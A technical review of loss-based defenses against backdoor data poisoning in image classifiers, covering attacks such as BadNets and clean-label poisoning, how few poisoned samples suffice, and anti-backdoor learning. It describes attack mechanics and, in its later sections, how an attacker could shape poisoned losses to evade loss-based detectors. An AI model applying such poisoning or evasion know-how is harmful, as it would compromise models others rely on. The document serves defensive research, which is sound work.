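# Loss-based isolation of poisoned training samples

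## Backdoor poisoning and the loss of a single training example

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model work normally on ordinary inputs but give an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the model by adding altered examples to the data that someone else will train it on. Loss-based isolation is a family of defenses against this kind of poisoning. During training, the defender computes each example's loss, which measures how badly the model currently predicts that example's label. The defender uses the losses to identify examples that an attacker probably altered, then trains in a way that keeps them from doing harm. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

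### How altered data plants a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard example in *BadNets*. They took photographs of American traffic signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto copies of the stop signs, labelled those copies "speed limit" and trained a detector on the mixture. The detector then classified about 90% of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On unaltered signs its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data. A customer who tests such a model on held-out clean images will not find the backdoor, because none of those images contains the trigger.

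Training adjusts a network's weights to make each label probable given its image. Stop signs labeled "speed limit" contradict the ordinary stop signs in the set. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) point out in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* that the network can tell the two groups apart only by the pattern. The weights therefore come to link the pattern to the target class, which is the class the attacker wants.

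A poisoned sample is a training example that carries both the trigger and the target label, and the poisoning rate is the share of the whole training set made up of such samples. Researchers most often test these defenses on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes of 5,000 each, such as airplanes, dogs and frogs. A poisoning rate of 10% on CIFAR-10 therefore means 5,000 poisoned images.

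In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to images from other classes and changes their labels to the target class, so anyone who looks at the images can see that the labels are wrong. A clean-label attack alters only images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct, but the backdoor is harder to plant because the network can learn the class with less reliance on the trigger. Some papers report clean-label poisoning rates as a percentage of the target class rather than of the whole training set. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) gives an example from CIFAR-10, where 6% of one class is 300 images, or 0.6% of the training set. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the training set, so a clean-label attacker with a single target class can poison at most 10% of it.

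### What the attacker and the defender can do

Gu and colleagues assumed that a customer hires an untrustworthy firm to train a network, so their attacker could change anything in the training process. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers a much weaker attacker, such as a dishonest member of a data-collection team, who knows neither the victim's network nor the rest of the training set and can only add a few examples. Loss-based defenses also assume that the attacker can change only the data. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022), the attacker can modify the training set arbitrarily but cannot change the network's structure or the training procedure.

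Unlike the attacker, the defender runs the training, and can change its objective, train extra networks, and read the loss of any example at any moment. But the defender lacks information about the data. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the first method of this family, assumes that the defender doesn't know the number of poisoned samples, their distribution, the trigger, or the target class. The data may even be entirely clean, in which case a defense that throws examples away only wastes them. The defender's position is roughly that of a company or government agency that has the computers to train its own models but gets its data from outside.

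Huang and colleagues also assume that the defender has no separate set of verified images, which many other backdoor defenses require. Some later methods relax this assumption slightly. For example, *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes the adaptive splitting defense as starting from ten clean images per class, or 100 images on CIFAR-10.

### The loss of one example

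A classifier turns an image into a list of probabilities, one for each class, which add up to one. The usual loss for a single example is the cross-entropy. For an image x with label y it is

ℓ(x, y) = −log p(y | x),

that is, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. If the model gives the label a probability of 0.95, the loss is about 0.05. If it gives the label 0.02, the loss is about 3.9. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes starts at about 2.3. Ordinary training only needs the average of these values over many examples, whereas a loss-based defense keeps them separate and compares them.

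A poisoned training example might be a photograph of a dog with a patch in one corner and the label "airplane". A network that has already learned the backdoor may give "airplane" a probability of 0.95, so the loss is 0.05, lower than for many clean examples. A network that can recognize dogs but has not learned the backdoor may give "airplane" a probability of 0.02, so the loss is 3.9, among the highest in the set. Either a low or a high loss can therefore be grounds for suspicion, depending on whether the model has learned the backdoor. Defenses that look for low losses rely on the tendency of networks to fit poisoned samples sooner than clean ones, while defenses that look for high losses must obtain a model without the backdoor.

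Turner and colleagues observed both situations. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and applied it to a CIFAR-10 training set in which 100 images had a trigger and a wrong label. The poisoned images tended to have high loss. In a second experiment, they trained directly on data poisoned with their own clean-label attack. Throughout training, the poisoned images had losses similar to those of clean images, and often much lower. When they removed the trigger from these images, the loss stayed high. This is good evidence that the network was relying on the trigger and had learned little from the rest of the image.

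### Measuring attacks and defenses

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues write it as

Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ],

where f is the model, T adds the trigger and t is the target class. The condition on the right keeps genuine airplanes out of the count when "airplane" is the target. With them in, a perfectly healthy model would score about 10% on a balanced ten-class test set. Not every paper states the exclusion: Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, define the rate simply as backdoor activations divided by triggered inputs. Differences of a few points near zero, between papers that may count differently, mean little.

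Clean accuracy is the accuracy on test images without the trigger. A defense has to lower the attack success rate while keeping clean accuracy about the same, since a model that guessed at random would also have a low attack success rate.

Both of those measures describe the finished model. Precision and recall measure the isolation step itself, which selects a subset of the training set as probably poisoned. Precision is the share of isolated examples that are poisoned, and recall is the share of all poisoned examples that were isolated. When Turner and colleagues inspected the 300 images with the highest loss under their small clean classifier, they found about 20 of the 100 poisoned images, for a precision of about 7% and a recall of about 20%. A random draw of 300 would have contained fewer than one on average, so the loss clearly helps identify poisoned images, but removing all 300 would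 still have left about 80 poisoned images in the training set.

The isolation rate, the share of the training set that a defense isolates, limits both precision and recall. Li and colleagues isolate 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, which is 500 images. Recall therefore cannot exceed 10% if 5,000 images are poisoned, and precision cannot exceed 50% if only 250 are.

Some detection papers, including *RPP* (2026), instead use the false positive rate, which is the share of clean examples that a method wrongly flags. Even a low rate can mean many wrongly flagged examples. If 100 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 are poisoned, a method with a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags 499 clean images.

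### The attacks that recur

Seven attacks appear again and again in the experiments.

- BadNets pastes a small fixed patch, typically a black-and-white grid, over one corner of the image.
- Blend, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a second image k, such as a cartoon or random pixels, faintly into the whole photograph x, giving αk + (1 − α)x with a small α.
- Trojan, which Yingqi Liu and colleagues introduced in 2018, originally worked out an effective pattern by reverse-engineering a trained network; Li and colleagues use a fixed watermark-like pattern under this name.
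- WaNet bends the image slightly along a fixed, smooth warping field, so that no foreign pattern appears in it; the attack comes from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*.
- The input-aware attack, often listed as "Dynamic", uses a generator network that makes a different trigger for every image, a design by Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*.
- SIG, from Barni and colleagues, lays faint sinusoidal stripes over images of the target class and leaves their labels alone.
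- The label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, abbreviated CL or CLB, first distorts target-class images slightly to make them hard to classify, then adds a patch.

SIG and the label-consistent attack are clean-label, and the usual versions of the other five are dirty-label. WaNet and the input-aware attack fit the data-only setting less well because they were designed for an attacker who also controls the training. Li and colleagues adapted the input-aware attack to this setting by using a ready-made generator to produce a fixed poisoned dataset.

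Both attacks also add some images that keep their true labels. In WaNet these images have a randomly disturbed warp, and in the input-aware attack they carry another image's trigger. They are meant to make the backdoor respond only to the exact trigger. They are similar to cover samples, which are training examples that carry the trigger itself but keep their true label. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) counts an extra 20% of the training set for WaNet and 10% for the input-aware attack, so at a poisoning rate of 50%, only 30% and 40% of the images, respectively, remain untouched.

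### How few poisoned samples suffice

Many experiments use a poisoning rate of 10%, but attacks can succeed with far less. Li and colleagues ran six attacks on CIFAR-10 at different rates, and four of them reached a success rate of nearly 100% at 0.5%, or 250 images. They also report that strong attacks such as Trojan and the input-aware attack can succeed with 50 or 100 images. Turner and colleagues found BadNets very effective with about 75 images, or 0.15% of the training set. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) reports that when the attacker chooses which images to poison instead of drawing them at random, BadNets reaches 91.8% success with 50 images and 98.4% with 500. On a much larger set of about 600,000 face photographs, Chen and colleagues needed around 50 poisoned samples for a success rate above 90%.

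A filter that removes most of the poisoned samples may still achieve nothing if it misses a few hundred. Suppose that 5,000 images in CIFAR-10 are poisoned and a filter removes 90% of them. The remaining 500 make up about 1% of the set, and at that rate Li and colleagues measured success rates between 97% and 100% for BadNets, Trojan, Blend and the input-aware attack on undefended networks. The two clean-label attacks were weaker, at 62% for SIG and 54% for CL. A filter that removes 95% leaves 250 images, which is still enough for four of the six attacks.

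It is uncertain how far such numbers carry over to other data. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defenses in their review were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, an even simpler set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which is far more demanding. Researchers seldom tried clean-label attacks. When Abad and colleagues reran selected defenses on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, performance dropped substantially.

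### Finding the samples and treating them

Every defense of this kind has to find the samples that are probably poisoned and do something about them. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) separates these tasks. It first filters out suspected samples with the help of a reference model, an auxiliary network used only to distinguish poisoned samples from clean ones, and then trains a new model on the rest. Other methods combine the tasks in one training schedule, but it is still useful to evaluate each task separately.

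Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with BadNets and isolated 500 images, all of them poisoned. When they discarded those images and retrained from scratch, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time because 4,500 poisoned images remained. They also used an equally accurate isolated set of the same size for unlearning, which raises the model's loss on the chosen samples so that it stops predicting their labels. This reduced the attack's success rate to 3%.

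How accurately a defense must identify poisoned samples depends on what it does with them. Unlearning can work from a small set if nearly all of it is poisoned. Discarding requires a recall close to 100%. Huang and colleagues divide the training set into a clean pool, which keeps its labels, and a suspect pool, whose images stay in training without labels. They state that they do not aim to separate poisoned from benign samples accurately. Putting many benign images in the suspect pool does only modest harm, as long as very few poisoned ones get into the clean pool.

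## Why models tend to fit a backdoor first

The fast-fitting assumption, on which low-loss defenses depend, is that networks fit poisoned samples sooner than clean ones. Training proceeds in epochs, each of which is one pass through the whole training set. If L_P(t) is the average loss over the poisoned samples after t epochs and L_C(t) is the average over the clean samples, the assumption is that

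L_P(t) < L_C(t) in the early epochs.

The assumption does not cover the end of training, when a large network has usually fitted nearly every label in the set and the average losses on poisoned and clean samples are both close to zero.

### The observation behind the assumption

Li and colleagues based the assumption on an experiment with nine attacks. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each attack in turn, trained a small 16-layer network (WideResNet-16-1) normally, and plotted the average loss for poisoned and for clean samples. Six of the attacks were BadNets, Trojan, Blend, the input-aware attack, SIG and the label-consistent attack. The other three, feature collision, DFST and the latent backdoor attack, target the network's internal features more than the pixels. In all nine cases, the loss fell much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones. After two epochs, the poisoned loss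 was almost zero for every attack except SIG, feature collision and the latent backdoor attack.

Li and colleagues concluded that networks fit stronger attacks faster, but in their comparison of nine attacks, the evidence for this comes largely from one. The three slower attacks had the lowest success rates, but only feature collision, at 88.5%, was clearly weaker. SIG succeeded 99.5% of the time and the latent backdoor attack 99.1%, while the six faster attacks all succeeded between 99.8% and 100% of the time. Li and colleagues tested the effect of the poisoning rate only with BadNets, at 1%, 5% and 10%, and the loss on poisoned samples fell faster at each higher rate.

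A poisoning rate of 10% makes a model more likely to fit the backdoor first, because in a dataset with ten equal classes the trigger is then as common as a whole class of images. In SIG and the label-consistent attack, every image of the target class would carry the trigger at this rate, so the trigger would perfectly predict the class.

Other groups have seen the same early pattern with BadNets. *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) reports that, with 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, loss fell faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones during the first five epochs. The gradient of the poisoned loss, which determines how far those samples move the weights, was also larger over that period. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead used mutual information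 to measure how much the network's last hidden layer reveals about the input image. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the network learned the BadNets trigger quickly. It also retained more information about poisoned images than about clean ones, which the paper attributes to the network encoding both the trigger and the original image. Training progressed differently across the six attacks the paper compared, so results for BadNets may not apply to other attacks.

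### From a strong attack to an early fall in loss

Li and colleagues also argue that a useful attack can hardly avoid being learned quickly. An attacker wants to poison few samples, but that works only if the network learns the trigger easily, in which case the loss on the poisoned samples must fall early. On this view, an attacker who wanted the loss to fall more slowly would have to accept a lower success rate or a much higher poisoning rate.

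It is realistic to assume that attackers want to poison few samples, since each altered image is another that somebody might notice. It is less certain that they will always insist on the highest success rate. An attacker who knows that the defender looks at losses might accept 80% if the poisoned samples then had losses similar to those of clean samples.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, give a more exact version of the step from few samples to an easily learned trigger. They treat the trigger as a feature, meaning any property that an image either has or lacks. Let g(k) be the average output of trained models on images with the feature when exactly k training examples have it. The output here is a margin, which is high when the model favors the image's training label. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

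s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

With no poisoned examples in the training set, the model should not respond to the trigger, so g(0) is low. If the attack works with p poisoned examples, g(p) is high. So g must rise steeply somewhere between 0 and p, and the smaller p is, the steeper the rise. Khaddaj and colleagues then assume that the trigger is the strongest feature among those that occur in the same number of examples.

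To test this, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of each of eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, and estimated how strongly the trigger affected the output on every training example. They then checked how well those estimates separated poisoned examples from clean ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Seven of the eight versions scored between 97.0 and 99.9. The eighth, a dirty-label attack at 5%, scored 60.9 because its training subsets held so many poisoned examples that adding another no longer changed the output. When they trained on smaller subsets, the score rose to 99.3.

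This is good evidence that triggers are strong features, but strength here measures how much an additional example changes the trained model, not how many epochs the model takes to learn the feature. The two can differ widely. At a 5% poisoning rate, one more poisoned example had almost no effect on the trained model, so the measured strength was near zero, yet in the BadNets curves of Li and colleagues the loss fell faster at 5% than at 1%.

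How easily a network learns a trigger also depends on its size and how strongly it is regularized. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) found in experiments that a model has to make its decision function considerably more complex to learn a backdoor. Strong regularization penalizes complexity, so it can keep the model from learning the backdoor while leaving it accurate on clean data. Large networks with weak regularization learn the backdoor easily.

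The weakest step in the argument is the last, that a backdoor which is easy to learn will make the loss fall early. Researchers measure the attack success rate after training, so a network that learned the backdoor halfway through can score as high as one that learned it at once. Li and Liu trained networks on 6,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and recorded how long the success rate took to rise above 95% and stay there. It took about five times as long with 3% of the images poisoned as with 10%. The success rate on test images is a different measure from the loss on training images, but the result shows that an attack can start to succeed late in training.

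The number of poisoned samples an attack needs is a poor guide to how early a model fits them. *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (2025) proves that one poisoned sample can be enough to backdoor linear regression and linear classification models. This result does not imply that the model fits that sample early, since one sample in 50,000 contributes only 1/50,000 of the average gradient in an ordinary training step.

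### One training step in a simple model

A small calculation shows what sets the pace. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers for two classes, gives an example x the probability 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)) of belonging to the target class, where w is a list of weights. If all weights start at zero, every probability is 1/2 and every loss is log 2, or about 0.693. One step of gradient descent on the average loss changes weight j by

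η × the average over all examples i of (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢⱼ,

where η is the step size, yᵢ is 1 for examples labeled with the target class and 0 for the others, and pᵢ is the current probability.

Suppose that one coordinate of x represents the trigger. It equals a in the poisoned samples, which make up a fraction r of the training set and all have the target label, and it equals 0 everywhere else. Each poisoned sample contributes (1 − 1/2)a to the sum, so after one step the trigger's weight is ηra/2. On a poisoned sample, the weight multiplies a once more, and the trigger adds

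ηra²/2

to the margin, the score in favor of the sample's label. With a = 3 and η = 1, this is 0.45 at a poisoning rate of 10% and 0.0135 at 0.3%. Doubling the strength of the trigger has four times the effect, whereas doubling the number of poisoned samples has only twice the effect.

So far the model leaves out the rest of the image. Suppose each image also shows one of K ordinary features, all equally common, with the value +1 if the image really belongs to the target class and −1 if it does not. In a dirty-label attack, a poisoned sample has the value −1 but carries the target label, so its ordinary feature contradicts its label. After one step, each ordinary feature has the weight η(1 − 2r)/(2K), which raises the margin of a clean sample and lowers the margin of a poisoned one by the same amount. With K = 10, a = 3 and η = 1, the results are as follows.

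| After one step | 10% poisoned | 0.3% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Margin that the trigger adds | 0.45 | 0.0135 |
| Margin that the ordinary feature takes away | 0.04 | 0.0497 |
| Loss of a poisoned sample | 0.509 | 0.711 |
| Loss of a clean sample | 0.673 | 0.669 |

At a 10% poisoning rate, the poisoned loss falls well below the clean loss. At 0.3%, it rises above its starting value of 0.693, because the model learns the ordinary features sooner than the trigger and those features indicate the true class. The poisoned loss is lower than the clean loss when ra² > 2(1 − 2r)/K, which for these numbers means a poisoning rate above roughly 2.1%. In a clean-label attack, the ordinary features support the label, so even a faint trigger makes the poisoned loss slightly lower than the clean loss. That fits the low losses Turner and colleagues saw throughout training with their clean-label attack,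 although their method also distorts images to weaken the ordinary features.

The 2.1% figure depends on the chosen numbers and does not carry over to real networks. The calculation covers only one step, after which the weights interact. It treats a trigger as a ready-made coordinate, which is reasonable for a patch but much less reasonable for a slight warp of the whole image. It also assumes that all images with a given feature look alike.

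Above all, a network builds its own features during training, whereas logistic regression uses fixed coordinates. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates the effect of this difference exactly for a model with a single trainable nonlinear unit. In a purely linear model, the attack's success depends on the poisoned fraction times the square of the trigger's strength, as in the calculation above. When the model can align its nonlinear unit with the trigger, success depends on the poisoned fraction times the fourth power of the strength. To use a hundredth as many poisoned samples, an attacker therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong against the model with the nonlinear unit. On MNIST images of threes and eights, with 1% of one class poisoned and a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded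 97% of the time with the nonlinear unit and 15% of the time without it. These results help explain why networks learn triggers from so few samples, but they describe fully trained models, so they don't show whether a network fits the trigger before the clean data.

### A race between the trigger and ordinary features

Li and Liu analyzed the order directly, for a two-layer convolutional network. In their model an image consists of separate patches. One patch contains one of K useful features, which points in one direction for the first class and in the opposite direction for the second, and the remaining patches contain noise. The attacker replaces a background patch with the trigger and changes the label. When the network's response to a pattern is small, the response grows slowly, and it speeds up as it gets larger. Leaving out constant factors, the times needed to learn the trigger and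 an ordinary feature are

T_trigger = n / (n_p σ₀ ‖v‖³) and T_feature = nK / ((n − n_p) σ₀ ‖u‖³).

Here n is the number of training samples, n_p is the number of poisoned ones, σ₀ is the scale of the random starting weights, and ‖v‖ and ‖u‖ are the lengths of the trigger and feature vectors, which correspond to how prominent each is in the image. The network fits the trigger first if

‖v‖³ / ‖u‖³ ≫ n / (n_p K).

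Li and Liu compare this to a race between the trigger and the ordinary features. Each ordinary feature appears in only n/K samples, while the trigger appears in all n_p poisoned ones, so the model can learn the trigger first even though poisoned samples are a small minority of the training set. The more varied the clean data, the fewer poisoned samples this takes.

For a trigger three times as long as an ordinary feature, the left side is 27. With K = 10 and a poisoning rate of 10%, the right side is 1, and the network fits the trigger far sooner. At 0.3%, the right side is about 33, and the network no longer fits the trigger first. The threshold is again specific to the model, which assumes a dirty-label patch attack and a trigger at right angles to every ordinary feature. The formulas for the two times also ignore noise. Still, the analysis shows that fast fitting requires a trigger that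 is prominent enough and common enough for the data at hand.

### When poisoned samples lag behind

*Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) proposed the opposite rule three years before Li and colleagues. The method keeps the samples with the lowest loss, retrains the model on only those, and repeats. Shen and Sanghavi had noticed that early in training, networks are more accurate on good samples than on bad ones, both on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong and on CIFAR-10 with a backdoor that used 250 watermarked images.

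The rule makes sense for ordinary labeling errors. Images with random wrong labels share no feature that predicts those labels, so the network can only memorize them one by one, which takes time. A dirty-label poisoned sample is also a labeling error, but it contains a pattern that predicts its label. How quickly the network learns that pattern determines whether it fits the sample slowly, like other labeling errors, or quickly, like an easy case.

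Li and colleagues explain the disagreement by noting that Shen and Sanghavi had studied only simple BadNets attacks. This is not very convincing, because BadNets was among the attacks that reached almost zero loss within two epochs in Li and colleagues' own experiment. The poisoning rate is a more likely explanation. Shen and Sanghavi's 250 images are 0.5% of the training set, one twentieth of the rate in the nine-attack experiment and half of the lowest rate at which Li and colleagues plotted a loss curve. However, the two groups used different triggers, and one measured accuracy while the other measured loss, so the comparison does not prove that the rate was responsible. If the network has fitted the backdoor first, a defender who keeps the low-loss samples would discard clean images and leave a training set with a higher share of poison than before.

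The broadest evidence against a general rule comes from Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*. They trained a larger network, ResNet-50, for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10 with one attack at a time and plotted the average loss curves for seven attacks:

- a patch of four pixels
- a single altered pixel
- blended random noise
- a blended dimple pattern
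- sinusoidal stripes, the only clean-label attack in the group
- Narcissus, whose trigger the attacker optimizes in advance
- a change to the image's frequency spectrum.

Every attack's curve differed from the clean one, but the network fitted the poisoned data faster than clean data under some attacks and more slowly under others. Alex and colleagues describe the earlier claims on both sides as "correct in context".

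They used poisoning rates of 1% for six of the attacks and 0.05%, or 25 images, for Narcissus, far below the 10% used by Li and colleagues. They also report that the order can reverse within a single attack. Blended random noise was substantially harder to learn than clean images at a low poisoning rate and easier once the rate was high enough, as expected from both the logistic calculation and Li and Liu's condition. At 1%, this attack succeeded 99.99% of the time on an undefended network, which casts doubt on the idea that a strong attack must also be learned quickly.

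An attacker could exploit the reversal. In 2021, Li and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to design an attack that keeps the loss on poisoned samples high without interfering with training. Alex and colleagues point out that an attacker can choose the trigger and the poisoning rate so that the loss curve for poisoned samples resembles the one for clean samples. This would also be a problem for their detector, BaDLoss, which flags loss curves that are unusual in either direction.

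### Average loss and the loss of each sample

All these curves show averages, but a defense has to decide about individual samples. If 5,000 poisoned images have an average loss of 0.1, all of them may be close to 0.1, or 4,900 may have a loss of 0.02 and the other 100 a loss of 4. In the second case, a filter that removes low-loss samples would miss 100 poisoned images, which is enough for the strongest attacks to work. Similarly, if 45,000 clean images have an average loss of 1.0, several thousand of them could still have a loss below 0.05, for example plain, typical pictures that the network recognizes almost at once.

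Some clean images also contain shortcuts. Khaddaj and colleagues cite earlier work on CIFAR-10 in which adding antlers to pictures of other animals or objects made models more likely to predict "deer". They argue that, without further assumptions about the data, no method can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature of this kind. A network may well fit such images as quickly as poisoned ones, and their low loss would then make them look poisoned.

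If models fit poisoned samples faster, the loss is more reliable for finding some of those samples than for separating all of them from the clean ones. When poisoned samples have a lower loss on average, a small group with the very lowest losses may be almost all poisoned, but a single threshold may still not separate the two kinds. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* reports that most samples with a low loss in a trained network were poisoned, but that some clean ones had similar losses, so a fixed threshold could not split the set precisely.

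Choosing when to separate the samples is also difficult. Li and colleagues considered removing the low-loss samples early in training, for example after the fifth epoch, but rejected the idea partly because some poisoned samples still have a high loss at that point. By about the twentieth epoch, many clean samples have a low loss as well. In a test where BadNets poisoned 10% of the training data, they trained a model normally for 20 epochs and then took the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. On CIFAR-10, only 26% of these were poisoned, or about 130 of 500 images, compared with about 50 in a random draw. The share was 21% on a 12-class subset of ImageNet and 89% on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs.

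## Isolating the lowest-loss samples early in training

Filtering by low loss alone misses some poisoned samples early in training and catches many clean ones later. Li and colleagues therefore designed anti-backdoor learning (ABL), which changes the loss function during the first part of training to give the network time to fit the poisoned samples while keeping the losses on clean samples from falling.

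### Local gradient ascent

Ordinary training takes small steps that lower the loss ℓ. In its first stage, ABL replaces ℓ with

sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ,

where γ is a threshold that the defender chooses. The sign is +1 when the loss is above γ, so training proceeds as usual. It is −1 when the loss is below γ, and a step that lowers −ℓ raises ℓ. Li and colleagues call this local gradient ascent because it raises the loss only as far as γ, whereas ABL's later unlearning step raises it without limit.

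The size of the push depends on p, the probability that the network gives to the label. The network computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the label's score is −(1 − p), so 1 − p measures how strongly an example pushes its label's score up or down. With γ = 0.5, the method treats three examples with losses of 2.0, 0.6 and 0.3 as follows.

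| Loss | Probability of the label | Value of sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ | Direction of the step | Strength, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.14 | 2.0 | lowers the loss | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.6 | lowers the loss | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | −0.3 | raises the loss | 0.26 |

If the second example's loss drops from 0.6 to 0.4, the next step raises it again. The loss on an easy clean image, which would normally fall close to zero, should therefore hover around 0.5, where the network gives the image's label a probability of about 0.61.

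### The procedure and its precision

Li and colleagues train this way for 20 epochs with γ = 0.5. They leave out data augmentation, such as random cropping and flipping, which can weaken the backdoor. They then compute the loss of every training example and isolate the 1% with the lowest loss (500 images on CIFAR-10). ABL uses these images to unlearn the backdoor later in training. The isolation step takes about 230 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with about 40 minutes for a normal training run.

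Li and colleagues measured what the ascent adds by running it in the same BadNets test as plain filtering, with 10% of the data poisoned. The table shows the share of isolated images that were poisoned.

| Dataset | Without ascent (γ = 0) | With ascent (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 89% | 100% |
| ImageNet subset | 21% | 100% |

The improvement is large, but the test is fairly easy. The network fits BadNets within about two epochs at this poisoning rate, and the defense only has to find 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images. A precision of 100% on those 500 does not show that a threshold could separate all 5,000 from the clean images.

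Li and colleagues also compared ABL with two detectors that use the network's internal activations instead of the loss. Activation clustering divides the images of each class into two groups with similar activations and flags the smaller group. Spectral signature analysis finds the direction in which the activations of a class vary most and flags the images that lie furthest along it. When each method isolated 1% of CIFAR-10, both detectors were precise against BadNets and Trojan but poor against Blend, the input-aware attack, SIG and the label-consistent attack. ABL had the highest precision against all six. Li and colleagues suggest that complex triggers covering the whole image leave no clear mark in the activations.

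### Why poisoned samples still have the lowest loss

The formula pushes a sample's loss back up once it drops below γ, whether the sample is poisoned or clean. If this worked perfectly, all the easy examples would end up near 0.5 and their order by loss would be mostly noise, so something else must keep the poisoned losses lower.

Li and colleagues argue that the loss on poisoned samples falls fast enough to "escape" the constraint. In their experiments with BadNets on CIFAR-10, the average loss stayed lower on poisoned samples than on clean ones at thresholds γ of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and the gap widened as γ rose. The experiments don't establish that the fast drop caused this gap, because they did not track how individual samples got below γ or why they stayed there.

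A closely related technique suggests one possible answer. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, proposed "flooding" to reduce overfitting, with no thought of backdoors. For a single example, the flooding loss is

|ℓ − b| + b,

where b is the flood level. Its derivative with respect to ℓ is +1 above b and −1 below b, exactly as for local gradient ascent with γ = b. The two losses have different values below the threshold (at ℓ = 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, flooding gives 0.7 and local gradient ascent gives −0.3), but training uses only the gradient. For single examples, they are the same method.

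However, Ishida and colleagues apply flooding to the average loss of a mini-batch, the small group of examples that the network processes in one step. *Class-wise Flooding Regularization for Imbalanced Image Classification* (2025) contrasts this with a later variant, iFlooding, which applies the operation to each sample before averaging. *Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding* (2023) points out that the original version only seeks a mean loss close to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a tenth of a batch is poisoned with a loss of 0.05 while the rest is clean with a loss of 0.55. The mean is 0.5, so flooding has reached its goal although the two groups are far apart. While the mean is above 0.5, every step also keeps lowering the loss on poisoned samples that are already far below it. Flooding the batch average is therefore compatible with isolation,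 because the threshold keeps the network from fitting everything and the samples it fits first have the lowest loss.

Li and colleagues replaced local gradient ascent with flooding at a level of 0.5, and the complete defense performed similarly against four attacks. Local gradient ascent was slightly better against Blend and the input-aware attack. They write both losses for a single example, and in that form the two methods' results should differ only by chance. If they used flooding in its original form, the result would instead show that isolation works without a separate threshold for each sample.

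Even with a separate threshold, the push back up can be weak. A clean image with a loss of 0.45 has a label probability of 0.64, so the ascent acts on its score with a strength of 0.36. A poisoned image with a loss of 0.01 has a probability of 0.99, so the strength is only 0.01. Because poisoned samples share a trigger, a few ordinary descent steps can lower all their losses well below γ before the sign changes, and the losses then rise slowly at first. This would give "escape" a concrete meaning, but the small upward pushes also add up across samples with the same trigger, so the effect may not last.

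Another experiment by Li and colleagues fits this second explanation. They trained with label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the label below 1, and isolated the images on which the network was most confident. With smoothing values of 0.2 and 0.4, the resulting defense was much worse against Trojan, Blend and the input-aware attack. They suggest this may be because the network was similarly confident on clean and poisoned images. With a smoothing value of 0.4 and ten classes, the usual formula gives a target of 0.64, close to the 0.61 at which local gradient ascent holds an example when γ is 0.5. Giving every example the same target is therefore not enough to separate clean and poisoned images. Label smoothing differs from local gradient ascent in how strongly it corrects large overshoots. At a probability of 0.99, it pushes the score down with a strength of 0.99 − 0.64 =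 0.35, which is 35 times as hard as local gradient ascent. The average losses that Li and colleagues plot are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

### Choosing the threshold, the isolation rate and the epoch

Clean losses fall almost as they would in ordinary training if γ is too small, and the network hardly learns the clean images if γ is too large. At γ = 1.5, for example, training holds the label probability near 0.22. Li and colleagues found that precision with BadNets remained 100% on all three datasets at γ = 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, although training fluctuated more at 1.5. They concluded that the defender can choose γ flexibly and that a small value is enough for stronger attacks.

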